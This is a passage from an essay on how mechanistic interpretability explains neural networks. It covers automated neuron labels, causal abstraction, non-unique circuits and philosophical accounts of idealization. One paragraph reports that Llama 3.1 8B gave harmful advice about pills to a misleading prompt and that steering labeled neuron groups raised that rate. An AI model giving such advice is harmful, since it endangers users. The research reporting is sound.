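The accounts do conflict when each is presented as the whole mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models rely on heuristics rather than a robust algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models use the clock algorithm. Both teams studied GPT-J, so the disagreement doesn't come just from studying different models. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one method among several. That seems wise, because GPT-J gets almost a fifth of these sums wrong, and an exact clock would get none wrong. The model may well store numbers on circles and use many of its neurons to apply heuristics to them.

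### Letting a language model write the labels

The pipeline *ADAG* groups neurons and names the groups automatically, but a researcher chooses how many groups there are. It records which input tokens each neuron depends on and which outputs the neuron raises or lowers, then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. This largely separates neurons that promote an answer from those that suppress it.

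One language model then writes a label, and a second model, given only the label, predicts the group's scores on each prompt. The label's grade is the correlation between the predicted and actual scores. On eight groups from a circuit for naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, an expert's labels and the model's did about equally well at predicting which inputs mattered (0.78 and 0.77). The model's labels were better at predicting effects on the output (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison somewhat favors the model, since it used the best of 20 attempts.

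A good score shows that a label works on the test prompts. If most of the sums ending in 5 in a dataset were 6 + 9, the mistaken label "sum ends in 5" would also score well.

The *ADAG* results also show that a group's effect can be the opposite of what its label implies. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful advice about taking pills in 28 percent of its responses to a misleading prompt. Switching off a group labeled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88 percent, as expected from the label. But doubling the activity of a group labeled "safety refusal trigger" also raised the rate, from 28 to 66 percent, although its label implies that the rate should fall.

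The pipeline's labels for addition are no easier to interpret. On 18 + 24, switching off the group "sums near 42" left the model 94 percent confident in 42. Switching off "first operand 86" lowered its confidence to 82 percent, although the problem contains no 86. Switching off or doubling any single group did not change the model's top answer. This would be expected if many heuristics contribute to the answer, but it also means that these tests do little to confirm any one label.

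### Testing a whole description by swapping values

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a high-level description matches a network. A researcher proposes an algorithm, maps each of its variables to a group of parts in the network, and checks whether changing the parts has the same effect as changing the variable.

Suppose a network adds three digits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. A researcher thinks it first calculates $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$, and that a group of neurons $G$ carries $S$. On the input (1, 2, 3), $S$ is 3 and the output is 6. On (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but gives $G$ the values it had on (4, 5, 6). If the description is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network's output matches the one the description predicts.

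A score of 90 percent does not show which swaps fail. If $G$ represents $a + b$ correctly up to 14 but stays at 14 for any larger sum, it will be wrong for ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits, which gives a score of 90 percent when digits are sampled evenly. The score would also be 90 percent if a random tenth of all swaps failed.

The score also needs a baseline. In a yes-or-no task, the algorithm might predict that 80 out of 100 swaps leave the answer unchanged. If the network normally answers correctly, a group of neurons with no influence on the output would score 80 percent.

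### When several descriptions pass

More than one description can agree perfectly with the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

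The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for an exhaustive search. The team tested two candidate algorithms with swaps, and both passed perfectly, with 159 successful mappings in total. They also searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85 such circuits, and each had an average of 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to its neurons.

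The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but still left more than one.

These counts probably exaggerate the conflict, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If one neuron passes its value unchanged to another, swapping either neuron's value has the same effect, and both neurons do carry the value. The conflict is harder to dismiss when two different algorithms pass the same test.

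Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatist could say that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the network, so it doesn't matter if there are others. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make the same predictions. People who want a single explanation could use stricter tests that require a description to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any part. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments.

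The pragmatic reply is fine for someone who only wants to predict the effects of the kinds of changes already tested, but it is less reassuring when the intervention is new, because explanations that give the same predictions for every past test may give different ones for the next.

### When the mapping does the work

Networks often spread information across many neurons, so researchers may transform a layer's activity before swapping values and transform it back afterward. Most use a linear transformation, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm perfectly if any reversible transformation is allowed.

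One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activity in the layer. A powerful enough transformation can then recover the input from the activity, calculate the algorithm's variable itself, and write back whatever activity produces the required output. The match is therefore evidence more of what the transformation can do than of what the network does.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with untrained language models that had random weights. Their transformations reached 100 percent accuracy on the indirect-object task, with an algorithm that those models could not have learned. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that can't do the task.

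Allowing only linear transformations avoids the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always do so. Kantamneni and Tegmark count their circles of numbers as evidence against the strictest version of that assumption. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a transformation should be, but they found that a perfect match required less complex transformations as training progressed, so the simplicity of a successful mapping may still be informative. At a minimum, researchers could try the same kind of transformation on an untrained network, since a match that also works there is not evidence of anything the model learned.

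### Comparing explanations without writing them down

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models work the same way without first describing how either one works. They make variants of each model by changing parts that seem not to matter for the task, then check whether a model's internal activity is more like that of its own variants than that of the other model. If it isn't, the two models probably share an explanation. The score is 1 when the comparison can't distinguish the models and 0 when it always can.

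They tried this on models that each used one of six known programs to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count its entries. Pairs of models with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01, so the score reflected broad similarities as well as exact matches.

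Earlier work had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for the indirect-object task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If the method is right, researchers could study a small Pythia model and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

Sun and Toneva's method avoids misleading labels because it uses none, but it depends on earlier choices. They make their variants by changing parts outside a published circuit, so if that circuit leaves out parts that matter, the variants may not work the same way as the original. They also measure similarity with linear transformations, which again relies on the assumption that Sutter and colleagues question. A high score indicates that one explanation would do for both models, but researchers still have to find that explanation and put it into words.

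## When a partly false description still explains

Biologists publish diagrams they know are partly false, sometimes about the causes the diagrams are supposed to explain. Textbooks typically show a gene switching on when a protein called a transcription factor attaches to the DNA near it. In *The Idealization of Causation in Mechanistic Explanation*, Love and Nathan (2015) find three mismatches between this picture and what biologists know about the process.

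The picture shows one molecule, but activating the gene usually takes a complex of molecules. It shows one attachment, but complexes keep falling off the DNA and others of the same type replace them, so removing any single one would make almost no difference. It also leaves out concentration, although whether the gene is active depends on how much transcription factor the cell contains compared with the repressor, a protein that keeps the gene off when it occupies the DNA.

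Love and Nathan imagine a gene that needs a 3:1 ratio of transcription factor to a second protein to be active. If the two proteins compete for one site and bind equally well, the transcription factor is bound for 75 percent of the time the site is occupied at 3:1, and for 67 percent at 2:1. The gene is active at 3:1 and inactive at 2:1, but the picture of one molecule on the DNA fits both ratios.

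Many philosophers expect a causal explanation to include every factor that makes a difference to the outcome, and no others. The gene diagram shows an individual molecule that makes no difference and omits a concentration that does. The attribution graph for "Aunt Sally" has a similar fault, because it holds attention fixed even though attention is the decisive factor.

Love and Nathan reject two defenses of the simple diagrams. They argue that the diagrams aren't sketches that biologists will fill in later, because biologists already know about concentration and keep printing the simple version. They also argue that Levy and Bechtel's defense of leaving out detail doesn't justify the diagrams, because it covers omission but not misdescription.

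Zach replies that the whole objection is conceptually inconsistent, and it does contain one clear inconsistency. Love and Nathan define abstraction as intentional omission, yet they count the omission of concentration as idealization. They also point out that the diagrams are compatible with both 3:1 and 2:1 ratios. A description that fits both leaves the ratio unspecified, so by their own definition it is an abstraction.

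The single molecule in the gene diagram is harder to classify. In *Zjednodušující předpoklady v nekauzálních vysvětleních* ("Simplifying Assumptions in Noncausal Explanations"), Zach and Zámečník (2024) discuss a similar case, the ribosome, which builds proteins by reading RNA. It moves back and forth, attaches, detaches and changes shape, but the usual picture shows a fixed sequence of steps. They find it unclear whether the picture contradicts the facts or only highlights the important stages. That probably depends on how people use the picture. Someone can correctly take the gene diagram to mean that proteins of this type attach here and activate the gene, but would be wrong to conclude from it that one attachment is enough.

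Zach's reply seems right about concentration, but the diagram still doesn't explain why the gene is active at 3:1 and not at 2:1, because it lacks the relevant factor, whatever we call the omission. The 2021 paper *Mechanist idealisation in systems biology* argues that idealized models can help to track how a behavior depends on features of the mechanism. The gene diagram does this for the binding site, because a reader can work out that deleting the site would stop the response, but it can't do this for a quantity it leaves out.

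### Three reasons to idealize

A falsehood isn't useful just because it is deliberate. Weisberg sorts idealizations by what scientists hope to gain from them, and each purpose calls for different evidence.

In Galilean idealization, scientists simplify to make a problem manageable and expect to put the complications back later. In minimalist idealization, they keep only the core causes and don't plan to add the rest. Love and Nathan note that both could produce the same model, differing only in their justification.

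In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several incompatible models because each captures something the others miss. Love and Nathan treat the gene diagrams as an example. The simple picture applies to a great many genes, while a model with concentrations and random binding describes a particular gene more accurately. They think textbooks leave concentrations out because models that include them are too specific, rather than too hard for students. Incompatible models can't all be true, so Love and Nathan advise caution about what we conclude about the world from any of them.

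Applied to circuit descriptions, the three justifications call for roughly the following evidence:

| Simplification | Galilean | Minimalist | Multiple models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped small terms | Restoring them brings the output steadily closer to the network's | Changing all of them together leaves the behavior in question intact | Another description covers their combined effect |
| Deleted error nodes | Better features absorb the error, and the main paths survive | Varying the error over its normal range leaves the behavior intact | Another description covers what the error contains |
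| Unexplained loss | Later descriptions recover more of the performance | The lost performance concerns other behaviors | Different descriptions work on different, stated inputs |

Researchers can restore small terms by lowering the pruning threshold, so they can appeal to the Galilean justification, that omitted details can be added back later. But the fuller graph is unreadable, and people keep using the small one. In practice, the important justification is therefore the minimalist one, that the omitted parts make little difference. It fails for the MLPs missing from the GPT-2 diagram, since removing eleven of them together reversed the model's preference.

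The Galilean hope is that larger sets of features will eventually replace error nodes. Engels and colleagues' results on autoencoders partly support this, since only part of the error looked like something a larger autoencoder would learn. The minimalist case looks weaker, because the error affected the models' predictions. The error could still be irrelevant to a particular answer, but showing this would require testing that answer.

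Unexplained loss needs the same kind of breakdown. Suppose a description raises the average loss by 0.2, but by only 0.01 on the sentences it was meant to explain. Most of the lost performance is then on other inputs, and a minimalist can reasonably ignore it. If the figures are reversed, the description fails on the sentences it was meant to explain.

The three accounts of addition are natural candidates for multiple models. To justify keeping all of them, researchers would need to show which account works for which problems or questions. Otherwise they could use the term "multiple models" to excuse any collection of incomplete diagrams.

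### Strevens: marking what makes no difference

Michael Strevens holds that a good idealization is false only about factors that make no difference to what it explains. The standard example is a gas model whose molecules never collide. Real molecules collide constantly, but the collisions don't help explain why pressure rises as volume falls. By setting collisions to zero, the physicist tells readers they can ignore them.

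This works well for some circuits. Take the three components that contribute 3.2 to a logit difference, and suppose each of the forty others can contribute anything from −0.02 to 0.02. The total must lie between

$$3.2 - 0.8 = 2.4 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3.2 + 0.8 = 4.0$$

The right answer is more likely than the wrong one throughout this range, so a researcher who sets all forty contributions to zero correctly treats them as irrelevant to which answer is more likely. But the contributions do change how much more likely it is. The right answer is 11 times as likely as the wrong one at a logit difference of 2.4 and 55 times as likely at 4.0.

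On a prompt where the large components add up to only 0.5, the same forty omitted components could reverse the answer. Strevens's defense therefore depends on how close the result is to changing as well as on the size of the omitted parts, so showing that each part is small isn't enough to establish it.

It also does not justify falsehoods about the decisive step. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, assuming frozen attention is harmless when explaining how the name reached the output, but it is a serious problem when explaining why the model selected that name.

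### Potochnik: revealing a pattern

Angela Potochnik is more willing to accept omitting or distorting factors that matter. Potochnik argues that idealizations help people see causal patterns, which are regular ways that changing one thing changes another. Such a pattern can be real even if many other factors affect the outcome. Potochnik describes idealizations as "rampant and unchecked", and Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, quote the further claim that removing them to gain accuracy "is not taken to be a goal".

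The GPT-2 circuit supports part of this. Its diagram omits the MLPs, which matter a lot, but it still shows how the model detects the repeated name and avoids it. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that repeating the other name as well would cause mistakes, and it did. The explanation would fail if a good one had to include every difference-maker, yet it clearly tells us something about the model.

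Potochnik's claim that idealization can go "unchecked" is much less convincing for neural networks. Pruning can create patterns, as it did in Drori's nonsense task, where a diagram of the pruned circuit would have made the pattern look like a discovery about the original model. To use Potochnik's defense, a researcher has to find the pattern in the original network too, by changing the proposed cause there and observing the effect.

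### Rice: distortion all the way through

Both defenses assume we can tell the distorted parts of a model from the accurate ones. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Collin Rice argues that many scientific models can't be divided like this, and that many idealizations distort the difference-makers themselves.

Normalization makes the worry concrete. Suppose the network divides its final vector by its length, which is 10, and the three large components then contribute 3.2 to the logit difference. If removing the small parts shrinks the vector to a length of 8, dividing by 8 makes every remaining contribution 25 percent larger. The three components now contribute

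$$3.2 \times \frac{10}{8} = 4.0$$

This exactly equals the full network's logit difference, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful. But all three contributions are wrong, which leaves no accurate part of the result to keep. The total matches only because the errors happen to make up for what the researcher removed.

A researcher can avoid the problem by measuring the three contributions inside the intact network and reporting 3.2. So Rice's argument is stronger against circuits run in isolation than against measurements from the intact network, with replacement models in between. A replacement model's features write to the residual stream throughout the network, so an early distortion affects everything after it, but researchers can disturb a feature in both the replacement and the original and compare the effects. Physicists can rarely test a simplified model against its target part by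 part.

Rice thinks that thoroughly distorted models can still explain. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* defends this view by appealing to universality, the fact that systems with very different physical features can show similar large-scale behavior. A distorted model may belong to the same universality class as the real system, even if it misrepresents the factors that make a difference to the system's behavior.

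Universality would do little to defend a circuit diagram, because it supports conclusions that don't depend on a system's parts, and a circuit diagram is mostly about parts. GPT-2 and Pythia both complete the indirect-object sentences, apparently with different circuits, so their shared behavior is no reason to trust a diagram of either one. Universality might justify a theory of why many networks learn the task, but not the claim that a certain head copies the name.

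The philosopher Kirchhoff questions whether idealizations misrepresent anything. In *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, Kirchhoff discusses the Hardy–Weinberg model, which shows that gene frequencies stay constant without mutation, selection or other evolutionary forces. The model uses an infinite population, which Kirchhoff considers a mathematical tool rather than a claim about real populations. One could similarly call the zero in an ablation a mathematical tool.

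In *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, Drayson struggles to see why this is better than saying that some parts of a model are accurate and others are not. That objection seems right. Calling the zero a tool stops anyone from reading it as a claim about the network, but researchers still have to show that using the tool didn't produce their result.

### Checking an idealization without undoing it

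Philosophers call this kind of check de-idealization. In the traditional version, which they often credit to Ernan McMullin, scientists remove the false assumptions or restore the missing details and test whether the result still holds. Knuuttila and Morgan argue in *Deidealization* that this is rarely a simple reversal, because models are less flexible than philosophers suppose and changing one takes creative work.

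Luo and Chua agree that scientists can't work back to a complete description of the world, since nobody has one. They propose a weaker standard, under which an idealized model has some justification if it is close, in the respects that matter, to a more realistic model. The more realistic model can have false assumptions too. Scientists can keep using the simple model after checking it against the more realistic one, which would answer Love and Nathan's puzzle about textbooks.

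One way to check is to vary a parameter. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

Here $P$ is pressure, $V$ volume, $T$ temperature, $n$ the amount of gas and $R$ a constant, while $a$ represents the attraction between molecules and $b$ the space they occupy. Setting $a$ and $b$ to zero gives the ideal law. Comparing the two laws shows where the ideal law is accurate enough to use. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, it gives a pressure about 0.4 percent higher than the corrected law does in a 25-liter container, and 25 percent higher in a half-liter one.

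For a circuit, the parameter could be the share of edges kept. At 100 percent the circuit is the full network, so the two must match, but that match is not evidence for a diagram with a dozen boxes. To support the diagram, the result must already hold at that size and stay the same as the circuit grows.

Luo and Chua also count agreement between different kinds of models as support. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the theory breaks down. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry assumption produced the singularities, until Penrose and Hawking proved that singularities arise under much more general conditions. In research on addition, the clock account and the attribution graph both include a way of finding the last digit, although the first uses waves and the second uses features. This agreement somewhat supports the last-digit step,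 but the two teams studied different models. Agreement is weaker for individual parts, since Li and Subramani's two methods found circuits that mostly didn't overlap.

A model can also gain support from its resemblance to a better-understood system. Some physicists argue that gravitational waves carry energy, partly on the grounds that they behave like electromagnetic waves, which certainly do. Luo and Chua insist that such an argument needs a physical similarity as well as matching equations. By that standard, the feed-forward loop's success lends little support to a language model circuit that shares only the three arrows in its diagram.

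Their remaining method is to track the gaps between predictions and measurements as a model improves. Newton's theory at first gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit slowly turns. Some astronomers doubted the theory until Clairaut carried the calculation further and accounted for the difference. The Bohr model of the atom did well at first, but discrepancies persisted through many refinements, and physicists began abandoning it before they had Schrödinger's replacement.

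Redwood Research had a similar small-scale success with causal scrubbing when it used the shortfall of its simple account of induction to find a much better one. Luo and Chua's standard also counts against refinements that widen the gap. For example, Ameisen and colleagues' larger transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs better but matched the original model less well when disturbed.

A model can be closer to the truth than its rivals by only a small margin, though. Luo and Chua cite the Ising model, a highly simplified model of magnets that physicists also use for gases turning into liquids. For one quantity, it predicted about 5.2, the older models predicted 3, and experiments suggested 4.2, so the Ising model was off by 1.0 and the others by 1.2. The better reason to trust it is that later refinements and experiments improved the agreement.

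Luo and Chua draw their examples from physics. Unlike physicists, neural network researchers have a complete description of what they study, because they know all of a network's arithmetic. They can't read this description as an explanation, but they can run it on any input and compare the result with the simplified version's, so they have less excuse than physicists for leaving an idealization unchecked.

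### What else makes an explanation good

Two descriptions may match a network equally well, so closeness of match can't always determine which is better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a case in which two teams gave apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model doing the same task. Their *Evaluating Explanations* proposes criteria for choosing between such explanations.

A valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability has to describe the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a continuous chain of causes and make testable predictions. Simplified circuits have trouble meeting the second and third requirements. An average activation that no prompt ever produces isn't a real state of the network. An error node interrupts the chain of causes, and deleting the node only hides the gap, so a careless reader might wrongly prefer the graph without it.

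Among valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend those with more "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They define accuracy as the probability that an explanation $E$ gives to the data researchers used to build it, and fruitfulness as the probability it gives to new data:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(x_{\text{old}} \mid E), \qquad \text{fruitfulness} = P(x_{\text{new}} \mid E)$$

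A partly false circuit description can still fit the data if it includes a realistic margin of error. A prediction that the logit difference is exactly 3.2 gives a measured value of 4.0 zero probability. A prediction of "about 3.2, usually within 1" is less precise, but it gives that value a nonzero probability.

Another virtue is co-explanation, which an explanation has when it connects observations. Suppose a model fails on each of two prompts 10 percent of the time. If the failures were unrelated, they would occur together 1 percent of the time. A circuit description that traces both failures to the same head might imply that they always coincide, which makes the joint failure ten times as probable. If they do coincide, the description explains a connection that separate accounts of the two prompts would miss.

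Simplicity counts too, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine it with accuracy in a measure of whether an explanation is "hard to vary":

$$hv(E) = \log P(x_{\text{old}} \mid E) - k(E)$$

Here $k$ measures the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would raise this score. With both terms in bits, an exception that takes 10 bits to state is worth adding only if it makes the data at least 1,024 times as probable. This penalty is a sensible guard against patching a circuit with special cases until it fits. Redwood Research's improved account of induction treats three heads as special cases, so by this measure its gain in performance alone doesn't show that it is the better explanation.

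The result also depends on which data go into the formula. Data about which name a model prefers may favor a short description, while data about exact probabilities may favor a much longer one. A researcher can't decide which kind of data to explain by adding up the virtues.

### One circuit, different questions

Luo and Chua compare an idealized model to a stick figure, which is accurate enough for studying how someone's arms and legs swing but useless for reading their expression. The description of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 is similarly good for answering one question and poor for answering others.

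The circuit description explains well why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". With the other attention heads ablated, the circuit keeps most of the preference, and interfering with the proposed mechanism produces the predicted mistakes. The MLPs are still running, so the description assumes their contribution without explaining it.

It does less well at explaining how confident the model is. The average logit difference falls from 3.56 in the full model to 3.10 in the circuit. At those averages, the model considers "Mary" 35 times as likely as "John", and the circuit considers it 22 times as likely. Even a circuit with exactly the right logit difference could get the probability of "Mary" wrong, because softmax also counts every other token. Suppose the logits are 4 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 2 for "the", and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. Then

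$$P(\text{Mary}) = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^0 + e^2} \approx 87\%$$

If the logit for "the" rises to 5, the probability of "Mary" drops to 27 percent. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is still 4, so a faithfulness score based on that difference wouldn't change.

Rare failures also need separate evidence. GPT-2 ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.3 percent of the test sentences, so a rule that it always does so is correct 99.3 percent of the time but predicts none of the failures. A circuit could match the model's rankings just as often and be equally uninformative about the remaining 0.7 percent. To explain those cases, researchers would have to compare sentences on which the model fails with similar ones on which it succeeds, and check whether the circuit fails on the same sentences for the same reason.

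For new kinds of input, researchers have to use the circuit to predict something before they look. Wang and colleagues did this with an extra repeated name, and Gao and colleagues did it with long nested lists. Without such a test, researchers can miss a circuit's failures. Drori's pronoun circuits worked on the kind of prompt used for pruning, but many failed on a slightly different kind that the full model usually got right.
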